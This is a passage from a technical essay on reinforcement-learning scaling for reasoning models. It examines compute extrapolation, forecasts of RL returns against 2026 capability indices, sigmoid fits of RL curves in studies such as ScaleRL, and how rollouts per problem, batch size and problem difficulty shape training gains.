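In older reasoning models, the useful length of an answer was probably limited by the length of the rollouts in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, believes that o1 and R1 had this limit, but argues that it has begun to disappear. He uses the term "compute extrapolation" when a model keeps improving beyond the length it was trained on, for example when a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning still improves at a million.

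He defines the threshold, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N, because a model is unlikely to learn much from rare, very long attempts. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5.

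Tillman wrote in November 2026 that developers had started to master this only in the previous year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings to be easier to reach in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. Outsiders can rarely verify these claims because they do not know how much compute developers used on each task in training.

Extrapolation changes the balance between RL and inference. A developer who wants a model to make use of answers ten times as long must train on longer rollouts if the model can't extrapolate, which raises the cost of RL. If it can, training can stay at shorter lengths, and only the users who want long answers pay for them. Ord's method would then attribute even more of the improvement to inference, although training gave the model the ability to keep going. The same RL run would also be worth more, because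 the finished model could reach higher scores. Ord's exchange rates may be out of date for newer models, because they come largely from o1, which in Tillman's view lacked this ability.

### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

In October 2025 Ord thought that using ten times as much RL as GPT-5 might bring one more jump in reasoning, and that this would be the end of cheap RL scaling. Checking whether cheap scaling has ended would require knowing how much RL compute GPT-5 and its successors used, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. Ord also suggested that companies "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence." The effect on the rate of progress would be easier to check. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay, reasons that if inference had driven most of the recent gains, as Ord believes, progress would soon return to its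 pre-2024 rate.

By late 2026, a year after Ord's forecast, the slowdown he predicted had not appeared. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score among models without extended reasoning rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, or about 4 points a year. The best score overall has since risen by about 14 points a year. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

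METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Much of the evidence for this acceleration comes from unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could instead show steady progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model.

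These indices may exaggerate general progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Easily checked tasks are also the tasks best suited to RL. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts had predicted. Ord may therefore be more accurate about everyday work than about benchmarks.

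But we can't tell from the record how much of the progress came from RL, mainly because pretraining improved at the same time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed dataset. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

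Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had little better perplexity than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That period is good evidence for the combined effect of RL and longer thinking. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, just when Ord's forecast came due, so the models that could have tested the forecast had better pretraining as well as any additional RL.

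The sharp change may be partly a measurement error. OpenAI used a small set of held-out data, and Zvi reports that Ord suspects an artifact. Zvi also mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. If the acceleration is real, it counts against Ord's broader claim. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. In that case, more compute was again making models more intelligent, but through pretraining, which Ord had described as stalled. His estimate of the returns to RL could still be right.

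The main uncertainty about Anthropic is how much AI systems contributed to its research. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI systems, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's gains come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd explains the jump at Mythos more simply by the model's size. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

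None of these explanations separates the effect of RL from the effects of the other changes. Better research may have made each unit of RL compute more productive, so scores could have risen steadily even if returns to compute alone were diminishing. Newer models may also use more inference compute on each task. To measure the return to RL, a developer would have to train copies of one pretrained model with the same recipe but different amounts of RL, and test each copy at several answer lengths.

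## Controlled training runs on a fixed model

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Khatri and colleagues started most of their runs from the same 8-billion-parameter model, changed one part of the recipe at a time, and recorded the score on held-out problems as reinforcement-learning (RL) compute grew. Pretraining stays fixed throughout each run, so any rise in the score comes from RL.

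### The sigmoid equation

They describe each run with the equation

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R is the score on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R0 is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as C grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how sharply the curve rises. Going from half of the eventual gain to nine tenths of it multiplies compute by 9^(1/B), which is nine if B is 1 and three if B is 2.

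Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours it scores 40%, halfway between its starting score and its ceiling, and its score is rising at a rate of 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. The table compares the sigmoid with a straight line that continues at that rate.

| GPU-hours | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
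|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 40.0% | 46.7% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| Straight line | 40.0% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.8% | 67.7% | 74.7% |

On the sigmoid, the first doubling takes 4,000 GPU-hours and adds 6.7 points, while the last takes 64,000 and adds 1.1. But the two curves are only 0.3 points apart after one doubling and 1.9 after two. Given Khatri and colleagues' two-point margin of error, a developer at the midpoint might need at least four times as much compute before the curves clearly separated.

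### Three rounds of runs

In the first round, Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe close to GRPO, changed one choice at a time, and trained each variant for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or longer if it stayed stable. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In the second round, they reverted one ScaleRL choice at a time to its original setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the rest. In the third round, they tested ScaleRL with larger batches, longer outputs, a bigger model, and a mixture of mathematics and code. The longest run reached 100,000 GPU-hours.

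ScaleRL contains no new method. Its main parts are:

- Generation and training run as a continuous stream, which leaves fewer processors idle than alternating between the two.
- If the model reasons for too long, the program inserts a phrase telling it that time is up and that it should answer.
- The program ignores problems on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and permanently retires a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.
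- The final layer of the model calculates in 32-bit precision.
- The training objective is CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

The last two parts deal with the mismatch between the model that generates rollouts and the one that trains on them. The generating model is slightly out of date and runs on different software. To correct for this, the update weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was generated. Rounding differences between the two programs distort this ratio, and higher precision reduces those differences. Extreme ratios can also destabilise training. GRPO and its variant DAPO stop learning from a token when its ratio moves too far in the direction of the update, while CISPO limits the weight so that the token still contributes.

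### What moved the ceiling

In the first round, the precision fix alone raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO also raised it substantially. DAPO was very sensitive to its upper clipping limit. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling of 53% with the limit at 0.26 and 48% at 0.27. That difference is more than twice their margin of error, but they estimated the margin on ScaleRL, and less stable recipes may vary more.

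In the second round these differences mostly disappeared. Every version of ScaleRL with one choice reversed had a ceiling within about two points of the others, including the version without the precision fix and the version with DAPO's objective. The choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. With a common ceiling for all versions, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. At those values, a run reaches nine tenths of its gain at 3.0 times Cmid with CISPO and 3.5 times Cmid with DAPO.

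Removing one of the changes does little harm, probably because several of them fix the same instability. The original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of rollouts were hitting the length limit. Some of the low ceilings in the first round therefore probably reflect faults in training and are weak evidence of what an 8B model can learn. Khatri and colleagues kept the precision fix anyway, and it improved results again when they compared ScaleRL with and without it on a larger model.

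The third round produced differences that lasted. These are the fitted values for its main runs.

| Run | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL on the 8B model, 768 rollouts per batch | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Output limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 17Bx16 model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |
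| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 |

Longer outputs and a batch of 2,048 each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, which is more than the margin of error, and each more than quadrupled Cmid. Changing how a fixed batch was split between problems and rollouts per problem had little effect.

The largest gain came from using a larger model, the 17Bx16 Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 groups of parameters called experts and uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. According to these fits, no amount of further RL with the same recipe would bring the 8B model level with Scout. However, the comparison does not count Scout's extra pretraining.

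### Why an early leader can lose

A recipe with a low Cmid and a low ceiling can outperform one with a high Cmid and a high ceiling for a long time before falling behind. The next table uses the fitted values for the standard and long-output runs and assumes that both started at 30%.

| GPU-hours | 4,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard outputs | 52% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
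| Longer outputs | 34% | 53% | 63% | 64% |

The curves for the longer and shorter rollout limits cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. Longer rollouts use more compute, so the model gets fewer updates from the same budget and improves slowly at first, but it can eventually solve problems that need more reasoning than the shorter limit allows. A larger batch also means fewer updates for the same compute, because each update uses more rollouts, but the updates are less noisy.

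At 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of the first-round runs, longer outputs trailed standard ones by 18 points, so a developer comparing them then would have rejected the longer outputs. To avoid this mistake, Khatri and colleagues recommend comparing fitted ceilings instead of current scores. They advise raising the ceiling first and improving speed second, which assumes a budget large enough to go past the point where longer outputs overtake standard ones. With 10,000 GPU-hours, standard outputs would be the better choice.

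### How demanding the forecasts were

Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained the 8B model with a batch size of 2,048. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the scores over the next 50,000 GPU-hours closely followed it. Fitting the curve to the whole run instead raised the estimated ceiling only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

This forecast was fairly easy, though. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could have added at most about three points, whatever the starting score. The forecast for Scout covered a nearly threefold increase in compute, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but it also started after the model had made about 90% of its gain.

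The run is better evidence that returns flattened. With compute on a log scale, a straight line through the fitted curve's values at 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicts that the next doubling would add 18% of the eventual gain. That doubling added about 5%, so returns in this run were clearly not log-linear.

The fitting method favours the sigmoid in one respect. The program searched for the best ceiling only between 45% and 80%, in half-point steps, so it could not have returned the 100% ceiling that the power law did. The restriction did not affect this run, because the fitted ceiling of 64.5% is well inside that range. It would matter for a run that was still climbing steeply when the data ended.

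### A second test of the shape

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both shapes on a model with more room to improve. This group, which is separate from the one that wrote *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 8,192.

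They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350. By then each run had used nearly twice the compute it had used by step 200. Most of the increase came from the 150 extra steps, and the rest from longer rollouts. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they measured performance on public benchmarks, including tests of programming and planning.

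Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid often fitted almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the run with programming problems flattened. For that second run, the sigmoid better forecast MATH500 (competition mathematics), AIME, ACPBench (planning) and the average score, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them as compute grew. In both runs, forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, where scores moved erratically from one test to the next.

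The same pretrained model, trained with the same algorithm, produced one run that flattened and one that did not. The run that flattened had also improved faster. On AIME 2024, the straight-line fits give it 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 13 for the mathematics run. It may have been further along its curve by step 200. If so, the mathematics run would flatten later, but a doubling of compute is too little to show it.

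The fitted slopes and ceilings also varied greatly between benchmarks. The next table gives the slopes in points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. Its last two columns give the ceilings from fitting the same scores against GPU-hours and against training steps.

| Training problems and benchmark | Slope | Ceiling, GPU-hours | Ceiling, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: MATH500 | 6.4 | 100% | 100% |
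| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Mathematics: LiveCodeBench | 2.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics: ACPBench | 10.5 | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| With programming: MATH500 | 7.0 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| With programming: AIME 2024 | 21.9 | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| With programming: AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| With programming: LiveCodeBench | 4.5 | 48.5% | 38.0% |
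| With programming: ACPBench | 12.9 | 76.2% | 74.0% |

On AIME 2024, one run's slope was above the 15 or 16 points that Ord read from OpenAI's charts and the other's was below, but both runs had much lower slopes on AIME 2025. We can therefore learn little about RL from a slope in points per tenfold increase unless we know the test and the training problems.

Some of the ceilings are unreliable. The mathematics run has a ceiling of 100% on LiveCodeBench only because the fitting program's upper limit was 100%, and its fitted halfway point is beyond a million GPU-hours. For the run with programming problems, measuring compute in steps instead of GPU-hours lowers the LiveCodeBench ceiling by more than ten points, even though the scores are the same. Cheng and colleagues write that two of these fits "do not establish long-run performance ceilings."

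### Why both shapes fit

Cheng and colleagues also derive the two shapes from a simple theory of RL. In their theory, the model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, from a fixed library and then carries it out. They assume that from some point in training the model gets no better at carrying out strategies, so later progress comes only from picking valid ones more often. They also simplify the training set to a single problem.

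Let p be the probability that the model picks a valid strategy. RL raises the log-odds of p, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). The rate is low when p is near 0 because there are few successes to reinforce, and low again when p is near 1 because there are few failures to compare them with. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in the same factor a second time, which gives

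dp/dC = k [p(1 − p)]²

where k is a constant and C is training time, which stands in for compute. Suppose that p starts at 10%. If reaching 50% takes one unit of compute, reaching 90% takes two units in total and reaching 99% takes about nine. Progress is quick through the middle and slow at the end.

Khatri's sigmoid and a straight line both approximate the solution to this equation over a limited range. Cheng and colleagues prove that if p moves from a to b, the error of each approximation shrinks at least as fast as (b − a)², so halving the range cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. In one of their examples, p goes from 65% to 95%, and the error is at most 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line. In their main text, however, they put the bounds below one point for ranges of up to 30 points.

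The theory explains why both curves fitted the first 200 steps so well, but it gives no reason to trust either one far beyond them. In the theory, the ceiling A is the score the model would get if it always used the strategies favoured by training, at its current skill in carrying them out. The ceiling is fixed because the theory holds that skill fixed. If RL also improves the skill, or if the model finds strategies outside the library, the ceiling can rise during a run. The derivation assumes that neither happens, but whether that is true is an empirical question.

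### Identifying a ceiling in advance

A more basic objection is that no one can measure a ceiling until a run gets close to it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted the sigmoid to runs that stopped before the plateau and found the ceiling "weakly identified", meaning that very different values fitted the data about equally well. It instead fitted a straight line to the part of each curve where scores were still rising.

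The invented model from earlier shows how severe the problem can be. Its sigmoid has a ceiling of 60%, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000. A second sigmoid with the same starting score has a ceiling of 100%, B = 0.79 and Cmid = 16,000.

| GPU-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60% | 24.4% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 24.8% | 28.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 87.1% |

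The curves stay within half a point of each other between 500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who stopped at 4,000 could not tell whether the model was approaching 60% or 100%. By 128,000 GPU-hours, the scores are 28 points apart.

Khatri and colleagues avoided the problem in their large runs by fitting the curve after most of the gain had occurred. Earlier fits would save the most money, but they are also the least reliable. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe had made 70% of its eventual gain and the long-output run only about 12%, so a fit at that stage could not have established that the long-output run had a higher ceiling. Changes that raise the ceiling but slow progress towards it are therefore the hardest to recognise in short runs.

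Fitting a straight line has its own weakness, because the slope depends on where the run is on its curve. For the sigmoid, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is

2.3 × B × (R − R0)(A − R) / (A − R0)

The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is small near the start, largest halfway up and small again near the ceiling. The model with a ceiling of 60% gains 23 points per tenfold increase when it scores 40%, but only about 8 when it scores 24% or 56%. A shallow slope could therefore mean that the gains from RL are nearly exhausted or that they have hardly begun. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes that slopes measured very early or near saturation are smaller and harder to predict.

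### What a fitted ceiling applies to

Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of tasks. Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling for a 14B model on AIME 2024 of about 36% when RL used mathematics problems, and 47% when programming was added. The same pretrained model scored 63% after they trained it to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, without any RL of its own, so neither ceiling is a limit of the 14B model itself. Imitation is no substitute for RL at the frontier, however, because it passed on abilities that the larger model already had.

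Something similar may be true of the problems that Khatri and colleagues used. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article, reports that 8B models can solve most data of this kind after simple training on written reasoning. It calls for the same experiments on harder and more varied problems. It argues that RL scaling curves are mainly useful for choosing between recipes on a given pretrained model, and that they reveal less about models in general than pretraining scaling laws do.

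Khatri's ceilings also depend on a fixed pool of problems. With 16 rollouts per problem, 7,400 steps of 2,048 rollouts make about 18 passes through the 52,000 problems. That repetition may partly explain why the run levelled off. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether a larger pool would raise the ceiling.

Higher scores on held-out problems from the training pool do not always carry over to other tests. Khatri and colleagues found that better held-out scores generally went with better AIME scores, but with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising. RL can even lower scores on tasks further from the training problems, as in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, where the score on a test of tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

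These limits may help explain why Khatri's curves differ so much from OpenAI's. With B = 1.92, the standard ScaleRL run goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain in one tenfold increase in compute. On OpenAI's o3 chart, which joins two models, the AIME score keeps rising through four tenfold increases. If OpenAI improved the recipe between the two models, each run could have flattened while the combined line kept rising. A broad mixture of tasks would have a similar effect within one run. If the model masters easy tasks early and hard ones late, its score on each task can follow a steep sigmoid while the average rises in nearly a straight line. The average would keep rising this way only as long as the developer had harder tasks to add and the model sometimes succeeded at them.

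## More rollouts per problem, more problems or longer attempts

A model can learn from a hard task only if it sometimes succeeds, and the chance of seeing a success depends partly on the number of attempts. A developer with more RL compute can generate more rollouts per problem, train on more problems, or let each rollout run longer. These choices give different returns, and the best one changes as the budget grows and the model improves.

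### When a group of rollouts is useful

In GRPO, a group of rollouts changes the model only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G rollouts is useful is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Here p^G is the chance that every rollout succeeds, and (1 − p)^G is the chance that every rollout fails. If p is 1%, a group of 16 fails completely 85% of the time, so it is useful only 15% of the time. A group of 512 is useful 99% of the time.

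| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (or 99.9%) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| 1% (or 99%) | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a 50% success rate, eight rollouts nearly always give a useful group, and more only make the group's average less noisy. At 1%, extra rollouts often determine whether the model learns anything from the problem. This is the basic argument for using more rollouts on hard problems than on easy ones. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with a 0.1% success rate may need 10,000 or more rollouts for a stable update. By the formula, about 4,600 would give a 99% chance of a useful group, but a group of that size would average fewer than five successes.

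However, the table makes wide sampling look better than it is. At a 1% success rate, 512 rollouts produce about five successes on average, whether they form one group of 512 or 32 groups of 16. With small groups, about five of the 32 are useful, and the model can improve after the first of them, which makes later successes more likely. With one large group, the model gets only one update, though a more reliable one. Experiments are needed to determine which is better.

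### How the best number changes with the budget

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this question. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most one time in 16. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per step from 32 to 1,024, with a cap on the total batch size. For each total number of rollouts, they looked for the combination that gave the best validation score.

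The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Larger groups, meaning more rollouts per problem, improved more slowly at first but kept improving after smaller groups had levelled off. With 32 problems per step, a budget of a million rollouts allows about 3,900 updates with groups of 8 but only 61 with groups of 512, so large groups are a poor choice until the budget is big enough for many updates. On the easy set, the best number eventually reached 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better.

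Some of the flattening in an ordinary RL run may therefore come from keeping the group size fixed. A developer can delay the plateau by increasing the group size as the budget grows. But Cheng and colleagues argue that the best group size must eventually stop rising if the model and the problems stay the same, because more precise updates cannot make up for a limited set of problems.

The best number of rollouts per problem levelled off at a lower value on the hard set, where groups of 512 ended with worse scores than smaller groups. This is the opposite of what the table would lead one to expect. Cheng and colleagues argue that many hard problems give no signal even with large groups, so large groups use much of their compute on problems the model still can't solve. Smaller groups allow more updates on the problems it sometimes solves.

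The best number of rollouts per problem also depends on the measure. On the hard set, larger groups were better for pass@4 because they helped the model find rare solutions to more problems, while smaller groups were better for the share of problems solved in all four attempts. On the easy set this was reversed, and large groups mainly made the model more reliable. A developer who wants the model to solve new problems should therefore use larger groups than one who wants the highest average score on the same hard set.

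Easy problems can benefit from hundreds of rollouts, even though eight almost always produce a useful group. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. In their theory, more updates are better than larger groups when training on a single problem. But when they trained on many problems together with groups of 8, some problems that the model had solved at least 30% of the time ended up with success rates near zero. Groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly for the same compute.

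The finding that the best group size rises with budget is well supported. Larger groups also performed best at high budgets with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and with two other training algorithms, although the best size varied between models and problem sets. The comparison between easy and hard problems is weaker evidence because the easy runs, unlike the hard ones, used two extra terms in the training objective to keep the model's outputs varied and close to those of the original model. The hard runs also had a lower limit on batch size. Cheng and colleagues report, however, that the choice of extra terms does not affect their scaling results as long as training is stable.

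### Why a narrower sweep found little effect

Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 and found little difference. They kept the batch at 768 rollouts, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems in each step.

| Rollouts per problem | Problems per step | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 58.5% | 2,542 |
| 16 | 48 | 61.0% | 2,542 |
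| 24 | 32 | 59.0% | 3,054 |
| 32 | 24 | 59.5% | 2,936 |

The ceilings differ by at most 2.5 points, slightly more than the two-point margin of error, and they do not rise or fall steadily with the number of rollouts.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, partly because the largest group in the table is only four times the smallest, while they covered a 256-fold range. The model's success rates also matter. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, a group of 8 is useful 94% of the time and a group of 16 over 99% of the time, so going from 16 to 32 barely changes the number of useful groups.

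The two studies also held different things constant. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison kept the number of problems per step fixed, so going from 8 to 512 rollouts per problem also made the batch 64 times larger. Some of the benefit could come from the larger batch, since increasing batch size also raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' study. In a second comparison, Cheng and colleagues fixed the batch at 8,192. More rollouts per problem still did better on the easy set in runs with many steps, even though each step covered fewer problems, but the hard set showed no consistent pattern. Khatri and colleagues expect that the split between problems and rollouts per problem may matter more with batches of 2,000 or above.

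A larger batch does not always increase the return on each rollout. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning? (2026)* used 8 rollouts per problem and varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 1,024. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was scaled with the square root of the batch size, the model improved by nearly the same amount per rollout at every batch size. Larger batches in this range would still let a developer finish sooner by using more processors at once. The result covers only the part of training that the experiment measured, and the advantage of a larger batch appeared late in Khatri and colleagues' runs.

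### Hundreds of rollouts on a model that had stalled

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more rollouts per problem could restart progress in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps of ProRL, an Nvidia recipe for long RL runs. One copy continued with 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems per step. Another used 512 rollouts for each of 128 problems, which made each batch eight times larger.

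| Run | Extra steps | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

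The larger groups gave higher scores in all three areas with a similar number of rollouts and about a quarter less time. One reason is that the training program discarded fewer rollouts. It dropped groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, and the share it kept rose from 41% to 62%. The 107-step run therefore trained on about 7.0 million rollouts, compared with 4.3 million in the run with small groups.

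Generating many answers to the same problem also made better use of the processors, nearly doubling generation speed from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts per second. Rollouts per hour of training rose by less, about 47% based on the totals in the table. A developer whose processors were already busy would save less time.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the plateau. Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, and it uses one often and the other 1% of the time. A group of 16 rollouts has an 85% chance of containing no examples of the rare method, compared with less than 1% for a group of 512. When the rare method is absent, training makes the common method more likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the rare method can become less likely even though it is correct. In their simulation of single-token choices, correct alternatives were no longer lost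 this way when the groups were large enough.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration and was not a fundamental limit of RL. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this model could still improve with a different recipe. It tested just two group sizes, and the number of problems per step, the batch size and the learning rate changed along with them. The gains were also small. After 174 hours on 64 H100 processors, the mathematics score was 1.3 points above the starting model's. When they compared the two recipes after about 140 hours each, the average difference over more than 10,000 results was 0.33 percentage points. That difference was statistically significant, but the test does not measure how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

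### Making a hard problem solvable first

If a model almost never solves a problem, raising its success rate can take much less compute than adding rollouts. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on one AIME 2025 problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had not solved in 4,096 attempts. They first trained the model to imitate 50 correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, which raised its success rate to 7 in 512, or 1.4%. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts would contain a correct solution only about 20% of the time, but a group of 512 almost always would. After 50 steps of RL with 512 rollouts each, the model solved the problem 80% of the time.

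Eight harder versions of the problem, with different parameters, tested whether the model had memorised the answer. The model already solved some of these occasionally, and 80 more steps raised its success rate on them above 80%. The original problem alone took 25,600 rollouts of roughly 10,000 tokens each, or about a quarter of a billion tokens. Using that many tokens on one problem is practical only if what the model learns carries over to many others.

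Their full method applies the same idea to about 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability. It adds worked solutions for a problem until the model solves it at least 5% of the time, then starts RL and uses larger groups if progress stalls. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 14.2% on held-out problems. The best competing RL method scored 5.8%, starting from a model trained on the same number of worked solutions but only one per problem. Training on multiple solutions per problem without RL scored 4.3%, so most of the gain needed both stages. But the method depends on solutions from a far stronger model.

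In a smaller experiment on group size, Chen and colleagues used ten problems and kept the total number of rollouts the same. They compared groups of 80 rollouts for every problem with groups of 40 for the easier problems and 160 for the harder ones. The second approach reached a higher pass@16, mainly because the model learned two hard problems that it had not learned with groups of 80. Ten problems are too few to estimate the benefit in general, and the second approach also trained the difficulty levels separately, which may have contributed to the result.

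Their theory suggests another reason why larger groups of rollouts can make a failing run work. Under its assumptions, the gain per rollout depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the number of rollouts per problem. If this ratio is too high, noisy updates make the model worse. More rollouts lower the ratio, but so does a lower learning rate, which requires no extra sampling. But a lower learning rate does not help the model find a rare success, so larger groups have a distinct advantage only on hard problems.

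### When the problems run out

More rollouts help little if the model has already learned most of what it can from its training problems. Suppose that, late in training, the model solves 70% of its training problems 99% of the time and the other 30% half of the time. With groups of 16, only about 40% of groups are useful, meaning that they contain both correct and incorrect attempts, so filling a batch with useful groups takes about two and a half times as many rollouts.

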